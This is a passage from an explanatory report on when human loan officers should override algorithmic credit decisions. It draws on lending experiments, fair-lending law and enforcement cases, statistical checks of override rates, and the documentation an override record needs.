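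This result supports overrides for borrowers about whom the system has almost no data. The landscaper isn't one of them, since a lender can learn a good deal from two years of W-2 forms and a credit file. The self-employed fisher, who may sell to a handful of local restaurants, is closer to the customers in the experiment. The result may not carry over to a 30-year mortgage, because trade credit lasts for weeks or months and the experiment was short.

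Officers may also choose their overrides better if they can see why the model reached its result. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, but the size of the improvement varied across the four combinations of information and explanation.

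Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Seeing the algorithm's reasons did not make evaluators disagree with it much more often, but it made them more selective about when they did. They did best when the factors the algorithm highlighted were inconsistent with each other. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. The main benefit was that evaluators wrongly turned away fewer sound borrowers, without a significant increase in risky approvals.

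The landscaper's first flag in June has this kind of inconsistency, because the W-2 forms in the application show a much higher income than the $3,600 a month that led to the decline. An officer who sees the reason for the decline next to the documents can find the mistake in a minute, but one who sees only "declined" may not look for it. Correcting the income removes most of the inconsistency, so the experiment supports the correction more strongly than it supports approving the loan at 43.9 percent.

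Human review can also reveal risk that an algorithm missed. LendingClub, an American online lender, set interest rates by algorithm and picked some borrowers at random for its staff to verify. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) used applications from 2007 to 2020 to match reviewed borrowers with unreviewed ones who had identical credit profiles. The reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. Because a higher rate can itself push a borrower into default, the researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate that effect from the reviewers' ability to detect risk. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly identified riskier borrowers.

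These reviewers made loans more expensive, whereas an officer who overrides a decline makes a loan possible. Someone who is good at spotting risks the algorithm missed may be no better than the algorithm at recognizing borrowers who are safer than they look. The reviewers probably also had new information, although Woo and colleagues credit them with reading the same information differently. According to a student article published by the D3 Institute at Harvard, they contacted employers to confirm that borrowers had the jobs they claimed. The article also cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification never completed it because they did not respond. Those who did respond may differ from other borrowers with the same credit profile in ways the profile doesn't show.

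### Approving what the AI declined

The study closest to everyday overrides is *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). It analyses 18,490 loans that about two dozen officers approved in 2024 at a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses.

The company relied on loan officers until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Chinese regulators then capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer offset high risk with a high rate, and it rejected more applicants than the company wanted. In response, the company brought loan officers back. The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and makes the final decision.

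The AI had recommended declining 60.9 percent of the approved loans. The researchers could not calculate the usual override rate, which is the share of all applications the AI declined that officers went on to approve, because they had no data on applications that officers rejected. The 60.9 percent figure also doesn't measure how often the AI was wrong, because the company had reintroduced officers to increase lending.

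Officers also offered easier terms. They approved an average of 161,846 yuan at 14.5 percent interest for 24.6 months, while the AI recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2 percent for 16.6 months.

To measure an officer's contribution, the researchers took the profit on the loan, subtracted their estimate of the profit under the AI's terms, and divided the result by the amount borrowed. In their example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000 and repaid it, which earned the company 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have drawn half as much under the AI's terms and repaid it on the same schedule, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution was therefore 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 percent of the amount borrowed.

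The average contribution went from −0.5 percent in the paper's December 2025 draft to +0.2 percent in the April 2026 draft. The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan in both drafts, but the estimate for the AI fell from 13,377 yuan to 12,109.

| | December 2025 draft | April 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate assumed for loans that the AI declined | The rate the AI suggested in case the company lent anyway | The average rate on loans approved in the previous month |
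| Average assumed rate, all loans | 18.15% | 16.39% |
| Average profit per loan under the AI | 13,377 yuan | 12,109 yuan |
| Average profit per loan under the officers | 13,153 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| Officers' average contribution | −0.495% | +0.209% |

The AI suggested terms even for applicants it would have declined, including very high rates for many of them. The December draft counts these rates as if the AI had collected them, although some borrowers might have refused to pay them. The April draft instead assumes that a company that declined these applicants would have lent the money to someone else at an ordinary rate. This lowers the assumed rate on declined loans by about 2.9 percentage points on average, which turns the officers' small loss into a small gain.

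The April assumption is more realistic, because a company earns no interest from a borrower it has turned away, but an average that depends this much on one assumption can't support a general claim for or against overrides. The average also doesn't show that officers' worst results in the December draft were much further from zero than their best. Officers improved on the AI in 52 percent of cases, but their contributions ranged from −27 percent to +11 percent after the researchers trimmed the extremes.

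Changing the interest rate does not fix a bigger problem, the assumption that a borrower would be just as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officer's. Liu objected most strongly to this assumption in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a discussion of the paper. If the officer lends more than the AI would have, the larger loan may be why the borrower defaults. In that case the officer caused the loss, but the researchers' method counts a default against the AI as well.

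The distortion can be large for an override. Suppose the AI recommends declining an applicant but sets a limit of 50,000 yuan in case the company lends anyway. The officer lends 100,000, and the borrower repays half and then defaults. Ignoring interest, the company loses 50,000 yuan. The researchers' method assumes that under the AI's limit the borrower would have borrowed 50,000, repaid half and defaulted, for a loss of 25,000. The method therefore attributes only 25,000 of the loss to the override. But the company would have lost nothing if it had followed the AI's recommendation to decline, so the override cost it 50,000.

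Chen and colleagues accept that their estimates of the AI's profit contain errors, but doubt that these errors bias their findings about when officers do well. As a check, they repeated the analysis on the 15,513 loans that did not default and got similar though weaker results. This check avoids the assumption about default risk but leaves out the 16 percent of loans that defaulted, the ones a credit manager would most want to understand.

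Liu suggested using actual late payments instead of hypothetical profit, and comparing applicants whose AI risk scores fell just above and just below the cut-off. Berg and colleagues used this comparison to detect manipulated ratings, and it would be especially useful for studying overrides.

The April draft also suggests that reversing the AI's decline did not in itself add value. Before adjustment, the contribution from overridden loans was 1.75 points higher than from loans the AI had approved. When the researchers adjust for differences in amount, rate and term, the gap is −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Officers seem to have gained on these loans by lending more than the AI suggested, which earns more if the borrower repays but increases the loss otherwise.

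### Personal ties, targets and fatigue

The average effect is uncertain, but the same data show some clear differences between decisions. Officers had to justify their decisions in written comments, which the researchers used to identify soft information, meaning facts the AI did not have as data. One officer noted that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest, and another noted that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. Company records showed where officers and borrowers came from and when each approval took place.

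The next table shows how much an officer's contribution differed when each circumstance was present, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. The estimates come from the April 2026 draft. A dagger marks those too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26† | +0.48 |
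| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02† | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20† | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15† |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31† |
| Application taken in a remote region | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20† |
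| Officer behind colleagues on approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00† | −0.60 |
| Approval just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22† | −0.85 |

Per 100,000 yuan borrowed, a comment about family support is associated with about 460 yuan more profit, and a home province shared by the officer and borrower with about 1,000 yuan less. On balance, the shared province did harm, probably because it made officers lenient, though some officers may understand people from home better than strangers.

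The effect of falling behind on approvals is smaller but applies to far more loans. The company encouraged the pressure to keep up by showing everyone's progress in real time on a large screen in the officers' meeting room. When the researchers analysed all the circumstances together, a long comment that mentioned family support was associated with a gain of 0.65 points, and being behind colleagues with a loss of 0.64. Hurrying to catch up could therefore cancel the benefit of learning something useful about a borrower.

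American car loan underwriters responded to incentives in a similar way. According to Indarte, the lender in the randomised experiment paid them an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount based on how their loans performed. The lender also required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk borrowers borrowing more than 125 percent of the car's value. Dealers take competing offers, so an underwriter who wanted to win a risky borrower's business had good reason to keep the loan just under 125 percent.

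Just below that line, the underwriters' borrowers were riskier and paid lower interest rates. After 36 months, the default rate there was 8 percentage points lower for the software's loans than for the underwriters', and the software's profitability advantage was 7.5 points, compared with 2.7 overall. A 43 percent DTI limit creates the same temptation, especially when an officer can choose how to average seasonal pay. The European loan officers who re-entered applications until the rating passed were also paid by volume.

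Changing how officers are judged may help. On 1 July 2024, the Chinese company began giving equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and the default rate on their loans over the previous 12 months. In the second half of the year, the penalty for a shared home province shrank by about four-fifths, and soft information about family and business prospects became more valuable. But being behind colleagues did more damage than before, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half and the screen was still on the wall.

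The researchers compared one half-year with the next, so something else may have caused part of the change. They also excluded loans that had not matured when they collected the data. This removed more of the later loans, leaving 11,375 from the first half of the year and 7,115 from the second.

Fatigue seems to matter less than ties or targets. Officers approved the most loans between 10 and 11 in the morning and between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, and their contribution at those times was 0.23 points lower over the year. In the December draft, decisions were also weaker in the half hour before the company's free dinner at 5 o'clock and in the last working hour on Fridays. The researchers treated the Friday result as a sign of weekly targets, though tired officers would produce the same pattern. After the July change, the peak-hour drop grew from zero to 0.60 points. Taking more care over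 each loan requires more attention, and officers may have had less to spare when they were busy.

The largest loss in the table, 1.47 points, came when the borrower had loans from other lenders. The officer then had to work out how several debts interact, which is mostly calculation. Liu's earlier research, which Chen and colleagues summarise, found that loan officers use fewer pieces of recorded data than a machine-learning model and give more weight to whatever stands out. Many applicants with a high DTI have several debts, so officers may do worst on the applications referred to them for high DTI. The car underwriters' results also worsened as loans became more complex, and Indarte raised another possible explanation, that complex loans may be easier to manipulate.

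The December draft found that, on loans the AI had declined, officers gained more from hearing about family support or the explanation for a lawsuit than they did on loans the AI had approved. They also lost more from a shared home province, the borrower's other debts and inexperience with the borrower's industry. Overrides appear to increase both the potential gains and the potential losses from officers' judgment.

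The harm from ties and targets is better established than the benefit of soft information. In one check, the researchers assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the AI's limit wherever that limit allowed it, which removes most of the effect of officers' larger loans. The losses from a shared province, a remote region and falling behind colleagues remained clear, but only two of the five kinds of soft information still showed a gain. Liu also suspected that the estimated gains are too high because the data include only approved loans, and so omit cases where an officer heard good news about a borrower and still declined.

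A lender can learn little about an individual loan from any of these circumstances. All twelve, combined with the month, the borrower's industry and the officer's identity, explain about 3 percent of the variation in officers' contributions.

People who overrule algorithms outside lending have a similar record. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs, and found that managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, so a lender has reason to track each officer's results before restricting overrides for everyone.

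### Seasonal workers

Explanations of lawsuits and unusual cash flow come closest to the landscaper's situation of anything these researchers measured. They were associated with a gain of 0.44 points and were the only kind of soft information with a clear gain in both halves of the year. Four winter months without a deposit are unusual cash flow with an ordinary explanation. But the measure combines cash flow with lawsuits, and the borrowers were business owners, whose income is harder to verify than an employee's wages.

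The car-loan experiment suggests the opposite, because the underwriters there did worst on applicants with high DTIs. How far that result applies to the landscaper depends on what the officer claims. If the officer says only that pay stops each December and resumes each April, and that the ratio over the last 12 months is therefore 41.7 percent, the claim is narrow and anyone can check it against the payslips. It resembles the targeted corrections that improved decisions in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If the officer also says that the landscaper is generally a safer borrower than the model estimates, the officer is judging the whole application, which the car underwriters did less well than the software despite decades of company experience.

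A direct test would need a lender that flags many applications from seasonal workers. The lender could give its officers discretion over a random half of the flagged applications and follow the resulting loans through at least two winters. It would need about 3,100 loans in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 7.6 to 9.6 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

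Few lenders make that many loans to seasonal workers, and existing public records can't easily replace an experiment. The Ginnie Mae data that Gao and colleagues used cover nearly all FHA loans but omit borrowers' income, so the researchers had to match the loans to a second federal database to get it. That database records only annual income, not which months the borrower received it.

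## Consistency between applicants and the risk of discrimination

A loan officer can be right about every borrower who gets an override and still treat applicants unfairly if the officer didn't look for the same facts about the other applicants. Lending is consistent when two applicants with the same documented facts get the same treatment, whoever handles the file. Studies of profit and default can't show whether a lender meets that standard.

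### How overrides become inconsistent

Suppose a hotel housekeeper with the same season, pay, debts and savings as the landscaper applies to the same lender in the same week of June. The software makes the same mistake with their year-to-date pay and declines them both. The officer with the landscaper's file knows that landscapers stop work in winter, so he asks about it, corrects the income and gets an exception for the remaining 0.9 points. The officer with the housekeeper's file doesn't think of hotels as seasonal and, without meaning any harm, sends the decline letter.

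Small differences like this add up over many files. For example, the software might wrongly decline 100 seasonal workers in each of two groups. If officers ask 60 people in the first group about winter layoffs but only 30 in the second, and approve half of those they ask, the first group gets 30 approvals and the second gets 15. A reviewer who read all 45 approved files would find a good reason for each approval but could miss the unequal treatment, because it is in the files that nobody reopened.

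The lender can prevent much of this by deciding in advance when an officer must ask about seasonal work. For example, the software could compare the monthly income on every application with last year's W-2 divided by 12, and require the question if the two differ by more than 10 percent. The landscaper's $3,600 is 25 percent below the W-2 figure of $4,800, so the officer would have to ask. An in-season wage of $7,200 entered as year-round pay is 50 percent above it and would also require the question, even though the system would approve that application. Fannie Mae's June average of $4,560 is only 5 percent below and would pass. Some differences will turn out to be due to a pay rise or a lost job, which the officer can find out with a phone call.

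### Disparate treatment

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants because of their race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because their income comes from public assistance. Treating an applicant differently for any of these reasons is disparate treatment. The prohibition applies to any aspect of a credit transaction, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, the official commentary on the relevant part of Regulation B, so it covers the questions an officer asks and the help an officer offers as well as the final decision.

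An officer who asks about seasonal work only when the applicant is of the officer's own race is breaking the law, even if the officer just wanted to help. Skipping the question because it is late on a Friday is inconsistent but not discriminatory. The files may look identical in both cases, so a lender with many innocent inconsistencies will find it hard to prove that they weren't discriminatory.

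Gaps in pay can tempt a loan officer to make prohibited assumptions. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not assume that any category of people will have children and lose income as a result. Suppose a man and a woman both have no wages from December to March. An officer makes that assumption by attributing the man's gap to a layoff and the woman's to time with her children, and then doubting that she will return to work. The officer can avoid this by asking both applicants the same question about the gap.

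The regulation lets lenders consider immigration status, which can matter for a seasonal worker on a temporary visa. But an officer who asks for immigration papers only from landscapers with Spanish surnames treats applicants differently because of their national origin.

### Disparate impact since July 2026

A neutral practice has a disparate impact if it falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose a lender refuses to count any seasonal pay, and most seasonal workers in its area are Hispanic. The policy doesn't mention ethnicity, but it will lead the lender to decline Hispanic applicants more often. Regulation B long allowed claims against such policies under the "effects test".

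The CFPB has now removed that test. It proposed the change on 13 November 2025 and issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, according to the law blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The bureau now reads ECOA as prohibiting a neutral criterion only if it is a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it to advantage or disadvantage people by that trait. It is still illegal to refuse seasonal pay in order to keep Hispanic borrowers out, but a lender that refuses it to save paperwork apparently no longer violates ECOA, even though it would decline the same people.

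The change matters less for individual overrides than for a lender's written policies. If officers grant exceptions to white applicants and refuse them to similar Black applicants, the claim is usually disparate treatment, which the bureau left in place. By contrast, a lender can evenly apply a written rule that only customers with $20,000 on deposit can get an exception, and still exclude one group far more than another.

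Opponents have challenged the rule in two federal courts. Two nonprofit groups and two fair-lending consultancies sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). In their complaint, the National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs argue that the bureau contradicted fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts (NFHA, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement by one of the groups representing them. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, says in its guide *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will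 agree with the bureau. The amended text was still in force at the start of December 2026, and apparently neither court had ruled.

ECOA protects a lender that relied on the bureau's rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That protection doesn't extend to other laws. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such claims, and the Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Private plaintiffs and states can still sue.

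In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that makes mortgages in several states would be unwise to stop testing its policies for disparate impact just because one federal regulation has changed.

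### Regulation B's rule on part-time income

A lender may not discount or exclude income because it comes from a part-time job. The lender may consider the amount of the income and whether it will probably continue, but the CFPB commentary requires lenders to judge this from the applicant's actual circumstances, not from statistics about a group.

Suppose a golf course groundskeeper works 30 hours a week from April to October and earns $21,000 a year, an average of $1,750 a month. With monthly debt payments of $700, including a new car loan, the debt-to-income ratio is 40 percent, below the lender's limit of 43 percent. But the lender counts only 80 percent of part-time pay, because part-time jobs end more often than full-time ones. It would therefore use $1,400, get a ratio of 50 percent and decline the loan. The regulation forbids this automatic discount, even if part-time jobs do end more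 often. If the golf course is about to close, however, the lender may reduce or exclude the income, because that fact is about this groundskeeper's job.

If the lender checks the reliability of some parts of an applicant's income but not the part-time pay, it must treat the part-time pay as reliable. But it may treat income from a second job differently from that of a main job, so a cook who umpires baseball on summer weekends has less protection than the groundskeeper.

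The rule covers the groundskeeper because the hours are short. It doesn't mention seasonal pay, and the landscaper works full hours for eight months. The CFPB's old Appendix Q covered seasonal income under part-time income and set the same two-year condition for both. That supports treating seasonal income like part-time income, but the appendix was never part of Regulation B, so it is unsettled whether the landscaper's wages count as part-time.

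A careful lender would give the landscaper the same protection anyway. Averaging $57,600 over 12 months counts every dollar, so it does not discount the income. Requiring a two-year history is probably acceptable too, because the history is the applicant's own. But a policy of refusing all seasonal pay would be hard to defend, because it ignores how much the applicant earns and how likely the pay is to continue.

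### Deposit Guaranty National Bank

In September 1999, the US Justice Department settled its first case alleging discrimination in underwriting decisions based partly on credit scores. The defendant was Deposit Guaranty National Bank, one of the largest banks in Mississippi (US Justice Department, *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination*, 1999). The bank used a custom score for about two-thirds of its home improvement loan applications, and its branch loan officers could override the result in either direction.

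The government alleged in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* that, between January 1995 and April 1998, officers overrode passing scores to decline Black applicants more often than similarly situated white applicants. Officers also allegedly overrode failing scores to approve Black applicants less often.

| Home improvement loans, 1995–1997 | Applications | Denied | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
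| White applicants | 5,513 | 493 | 8.9% |
| Black applicants | 2,597 | 830 | 32.0% |

These raw rates are weak evidence about overrides because they include the third of applications that the bank didn't score and don't account for differences in income or credit history. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised the bank, therefore looked at the scored applications and controlled for the other neutral factors that the bank used. It concluded that Black applicants were still at least three times as likely to be rejected.

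The Justice Department's *Complaint* alleges intentional discrimination, based on the OCC's statistics and the way the bank ran its overrides. Individual officers could make overrides, but they applied inconsistent criteria and kept poor documentation, and the bank did too little monitoring. The complaint cites no prejudiced remark by an officer and no individual applicant's story. Because the allegation was of intentional discrimination, a lender with a similar pattern today couldn't rely on the 2026 change to Regulation B to avoid such a case.

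The bank denied the allegations and said that non-discriminatory reasons explained the disparities. The two sides settled without a trial or an admission, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The bank paid $3 million for an estimated 250 applicants, or about $12,000 each.

The settlement still allowed overrides but barred branch officers from using subjective discretion on these loans. It kept in place the system of the bank's new owner, which had begun to replace the old one in 1998. Under that system, a central office underwrote the loans, only a few senior managers could make policy-level overrides, and the bank limited the percentage of scores that they could override. In a report from the same year, the Justice Department mentioned another open investigation into similar overrides.

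### Earnest Operations

In a more recent case, which involved AI models, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement in July 2025 with Earnest Operations, a private student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's first set of allegations was about people overriding the company's algorithms, although news of the settlement focused on the algorithms themselves.

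Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or credit committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The office alleged that until 2018 underwriters in practice overrode both decisions and prices at their own discretion. Earnest allegedly had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them. It gave underwriters a five-page list of factors to consider without telling them how to balance them.

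An underwriter could, for example, offer someone with a job at a top law firm better terms than the model's score allowed. The office alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes, and that one manual adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold. It also cited internal messages in which staff discussed individual underwriters' biases.

The agreement contains no finding that any of these allegations is true, and Earnest denied them and denied breaking the law. The office alleged that the overrides were unfair or deceptive under the state's consumer protection law, but not that they produced a racial disparity. Its specific claim of racial disparity concerned a variable in one of the models, the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which it said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

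In Deposit Guaranty, the government relied on a statistical gap between racial groups, but Massachusetts objected to the unwritten discretion itself. Earnest may still use human judgment under the agreement, but if it does, it must train its underwriters in fair-lending law, assess their decisions every year, put controls on overrides, and document each decision.

### Comparing override rates

A lender can begin a check of its own overrides with simple counts. Suppose that in one year its officers approve 40 of 400 declined applicants in one group and 10 of 200 in another. The override rates are 10 percent and 5 percent. The usual test for a difference between two rates is

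z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two override rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of declined applicants, and p is the rate for everyone together, here 50 ÷ 600, or 8.3 percent. The gap of 5 points divided by a standard error of 2.4 points gives a z of about 2.1. If both groups really had the same chance of an override, a gap at least this large would occur by luck about 4 times in 100.

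This is weak evidence, because a common correction for small counts lowers z to 1.93, just under the conventional cut-off of 1.96, and two more approvals in the second group would lower the uncorrected z to 1.6. A lender that makes ten independent comparisons, such as by race, sex and age, also has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm at this cut-off. A small lender may have too few applicants for the test to detect a real difference. With 4 overrides among 40 applicants and 1 among 20, the rates are the same as before but z is only 0.7, so the lender would learn more by reading similar files side by side.

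Even a solid result would not show that officers had treated similar people differently. To check that, the lender has to compare applicants with the same grounds for an override, starting with documented seasonal income. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

| Overrides among declined applicants | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
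| **Case A: seasonal income more common in the first group** | | |
| With documented seasonal income | 36 of 240 (15%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Without it | 4 of 160 (2.5%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |
| **Case B: seasonal income equally common** | | |
| With documented seasonal income | 36 of 160 (22.5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Without it | 4 of 240 (1.7%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

In case A, seasonal workers have the same chance of an override in both groups, and the first group has a higher overall rate only because it has more seasonal workers. In case B, seasonal workers in the first group are more than twice as likely to get an override as those in the second. The z-statistic for that comparison is 2.4, which is higher than for the totals even though it covers fewer people.

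The equal override rates in Case A can hide unequal treatment if officers document seasonal income less often in one group. Suppose that 120 people in the second group had seasonal income, but officers documented it for only 40 because they didn't ask the others. If none of the other 80 got an override, the true rates for seasonal workers are 15 percent in the first group (36 of 240) and 5 percent in the second (6 of 120). The lender should therefore identify seasonal workers from records that exist before any officer calls the applicant, such as W-2 forms and payslips.

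The lender should then compare applicants who were about equally far over the limit and had similar savings and credit scores. It should also count input corrections, because if officers correct incomes more readily for one group, those applicants may pass without an override and the advantage won't appear in the override rates. The lender should also compare high-side overrides, which were half of the alleged pattern in Deposit Guaranty.

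Mortgage lenders have data on race and sex for these tests because federal law requires them to collect it. For most other loans, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race except in a self-test, so they have to estimate it, often from surnames and addresses.

If the gap remains, the lender can't close it by approving ten more applicants from the second group because of their race, since that would also be disparate treatment. The lender can reopen the second group's declined files, ask the questions that officers failed to ask, and approve whoever qualifies.

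### Whether to ban overrides

A lender could respond to these cases by prohibiting overrides altogether. Human discretion introduces bias that a lender may not detect for years, and the experiments on car loans and FHA mortgages give little reason to think that ordinary underwriters improve decisions enough to justify that risk. A ban would also make consistency easy to check, because any approval of a declined applicant would be a violation.

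But the software is consistently wrong when it makes the same mistake with year-to-date pay for every landscaper, and a ban that let nobody question the result would leave that mistake uncorrected. In the earlier example of 100 wrongly declined seasonal workers in each group, officers asked more people in one group than in the other, and approved 30 in the first and 15 in the second. A ban would reduce both numbers to zero, while asking everyone would raise both to 50 if officers still approved half of those they asked.

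Banning overrides doesn't remove human judgment from lending, since people choose a model's variables and the data it learns from. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest designed one of its models, at least in part, to replicate earlier lending decisions that the office considered arbitrary. If a lender trains a model on biased overrides and then bans new ones, the bias stays in the model.

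Sending more applicants to a human reviewer can have drawbacks for them as well as benefits. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed under UK law the practice of having people decide cases where a model's prediction is uncertain. In what they call selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and a person decides without it. In selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain.

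Predictions may be uncertain more often for groups with less data in past lending records. Under abstention, more of these groups' applications would go to manual review, where they would wait longer and depend more on the individual officer. Two equally creditworthy people could therefore face different procedures because the model had less data on one person's group. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this disadvantage could count as discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. They consider friction legally safer because the officer still has the prediction, but they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. Their credit model is hypothetical, so the analysis shows who might bear the burden of human review but doesn't measure who gains from overrides.

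Their measure of uncertainty would also miss the landscaper. They use entropy, which for a predicted default probability p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the predicted probability of default is 50 percent. If a lender had a person review applications with an entropy of 0.9 or more, it would select those with predicted probabilities between about 32 and 68 percent. A 7.6 percent chance of default has an entropy of only 0.39, and doubling the chance to 15.2 percent raises it to 0.61. A model given the wrong income can make a wrong prediction with low entropy, and a program that only compares a ratio with 43 percent produces no probability from which to calculate entropy. Comparing the entered income with the W-2 is a better way to find seasonal workers.

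Handling these tasks separately is a better policy than banning them all. Correcting a wrong income figure requires no discretion, so the lender should do it for every applicant. A written exception can cover many of the remaining cases, such as applicants with two steady seasons, a 12-month ratio within the limit and enough savings after closing to last the winter. The housekeeper would then qualify on the same terms as the landscaper. Only cases outside the written grounds would need open-ended judgment, and a few senior people should decide them, as at Deposit Guaranty after 1998. Some good borrowers with unusual circumstances will probably be refused loans that a branch officer would have been right to make.

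A percentage cap like Deposit Guaranty's needs more care at a lender with many seasonal applicants. Suppose the lender allows overrides on 5 percent of declines each year, and a branch in a resort town expects 200 declines, so it can make ten overrides. If twelve landscapers and hotel workers with good grounds apply between April and July, when Fannie Mae's average leaves their incomes too low, the last two will be declined because they applied last. The cap is meant to limit discretionary overrides, so exceptions that meet the written conditions shouldn't count towards it.

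## What the record of an override should contain

A lender can compare the landscaper's exception with the housekeeper's decline only if someone wrote down how the landscaper got the exception. A good record lets a reviewer who has never met the applicant reconstruct the decision and judge whether another applicant with the same facts would have received the same exception.

Banking supervisors already apply the first half of this test to credit ratings. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, an international standard for banks that rate their own borrowers, requires written rating definitions clear enough for an auditor or supervisor to replicate a rating. Similarly, Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* says staff should document human decisions so that a third party can understand and replicate the result.

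The second half is harder to meet. If an officer writes only that an applicant has always kept her word, a reviewer can't check other applicants' files for the same quality.

### The fields

The record needs the system's result, the inputs, and the versions of the software and the lending policy, because all of these can change and the reviewer has to start from what the officer saw. If the lender fixes its year-to-date calculation in September, anyone who reruns the landscaper's June application will get 43.9 percent instead of 55.6 percent and won't see why an officer stepped in. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for US bank examiners, describes a dated log in which banks note changes to cut-offs and override policies. With a version number and a log like this, the reviewer can judge the decision by the rules that applied when it was made.

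Any correction to the inputs needs its own entry, separate from the override. European Banking Authority guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), list overrides of a rating's inputs and overrides of its output as separate uses of judgment. If an officer records the landscaper's two steps in one note, a reviewer can't tell how much of the change came from arithmetic and how much from discretion.

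Officers should record corrections even when the credit decision stays the same. The OCC describes reports that sort scoring errors into significant and minor, where an error is minor if correcting it wouldn't change the decision. The landscaper's incorrect income figure is a minor error by that definition, although it makes the excess over the limit look far larger than it is.

The officer should next state the fact that the system lacked, specifically enough that someone else could prove it wrong. "Seasonal worker" is too vague. A better entry would state how many paid and unpaid months the prescribed average covers.

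The evidence has to prove that particular fact. A W-2 shows the year's total but not which months the worker earned it in, so two W-2s for $57,600 don't prove a winter layoff. The officer also needs a payslip from the end of last June, which shows $21,600 for the year to date. Subtracting this from last year's W-2 leaves $36,000 for July to December, and adding this year's $21,600 gives $57,600 for the last 12 months. Anyone with those three documents can check the 12-month ratio of 41.7 percent.

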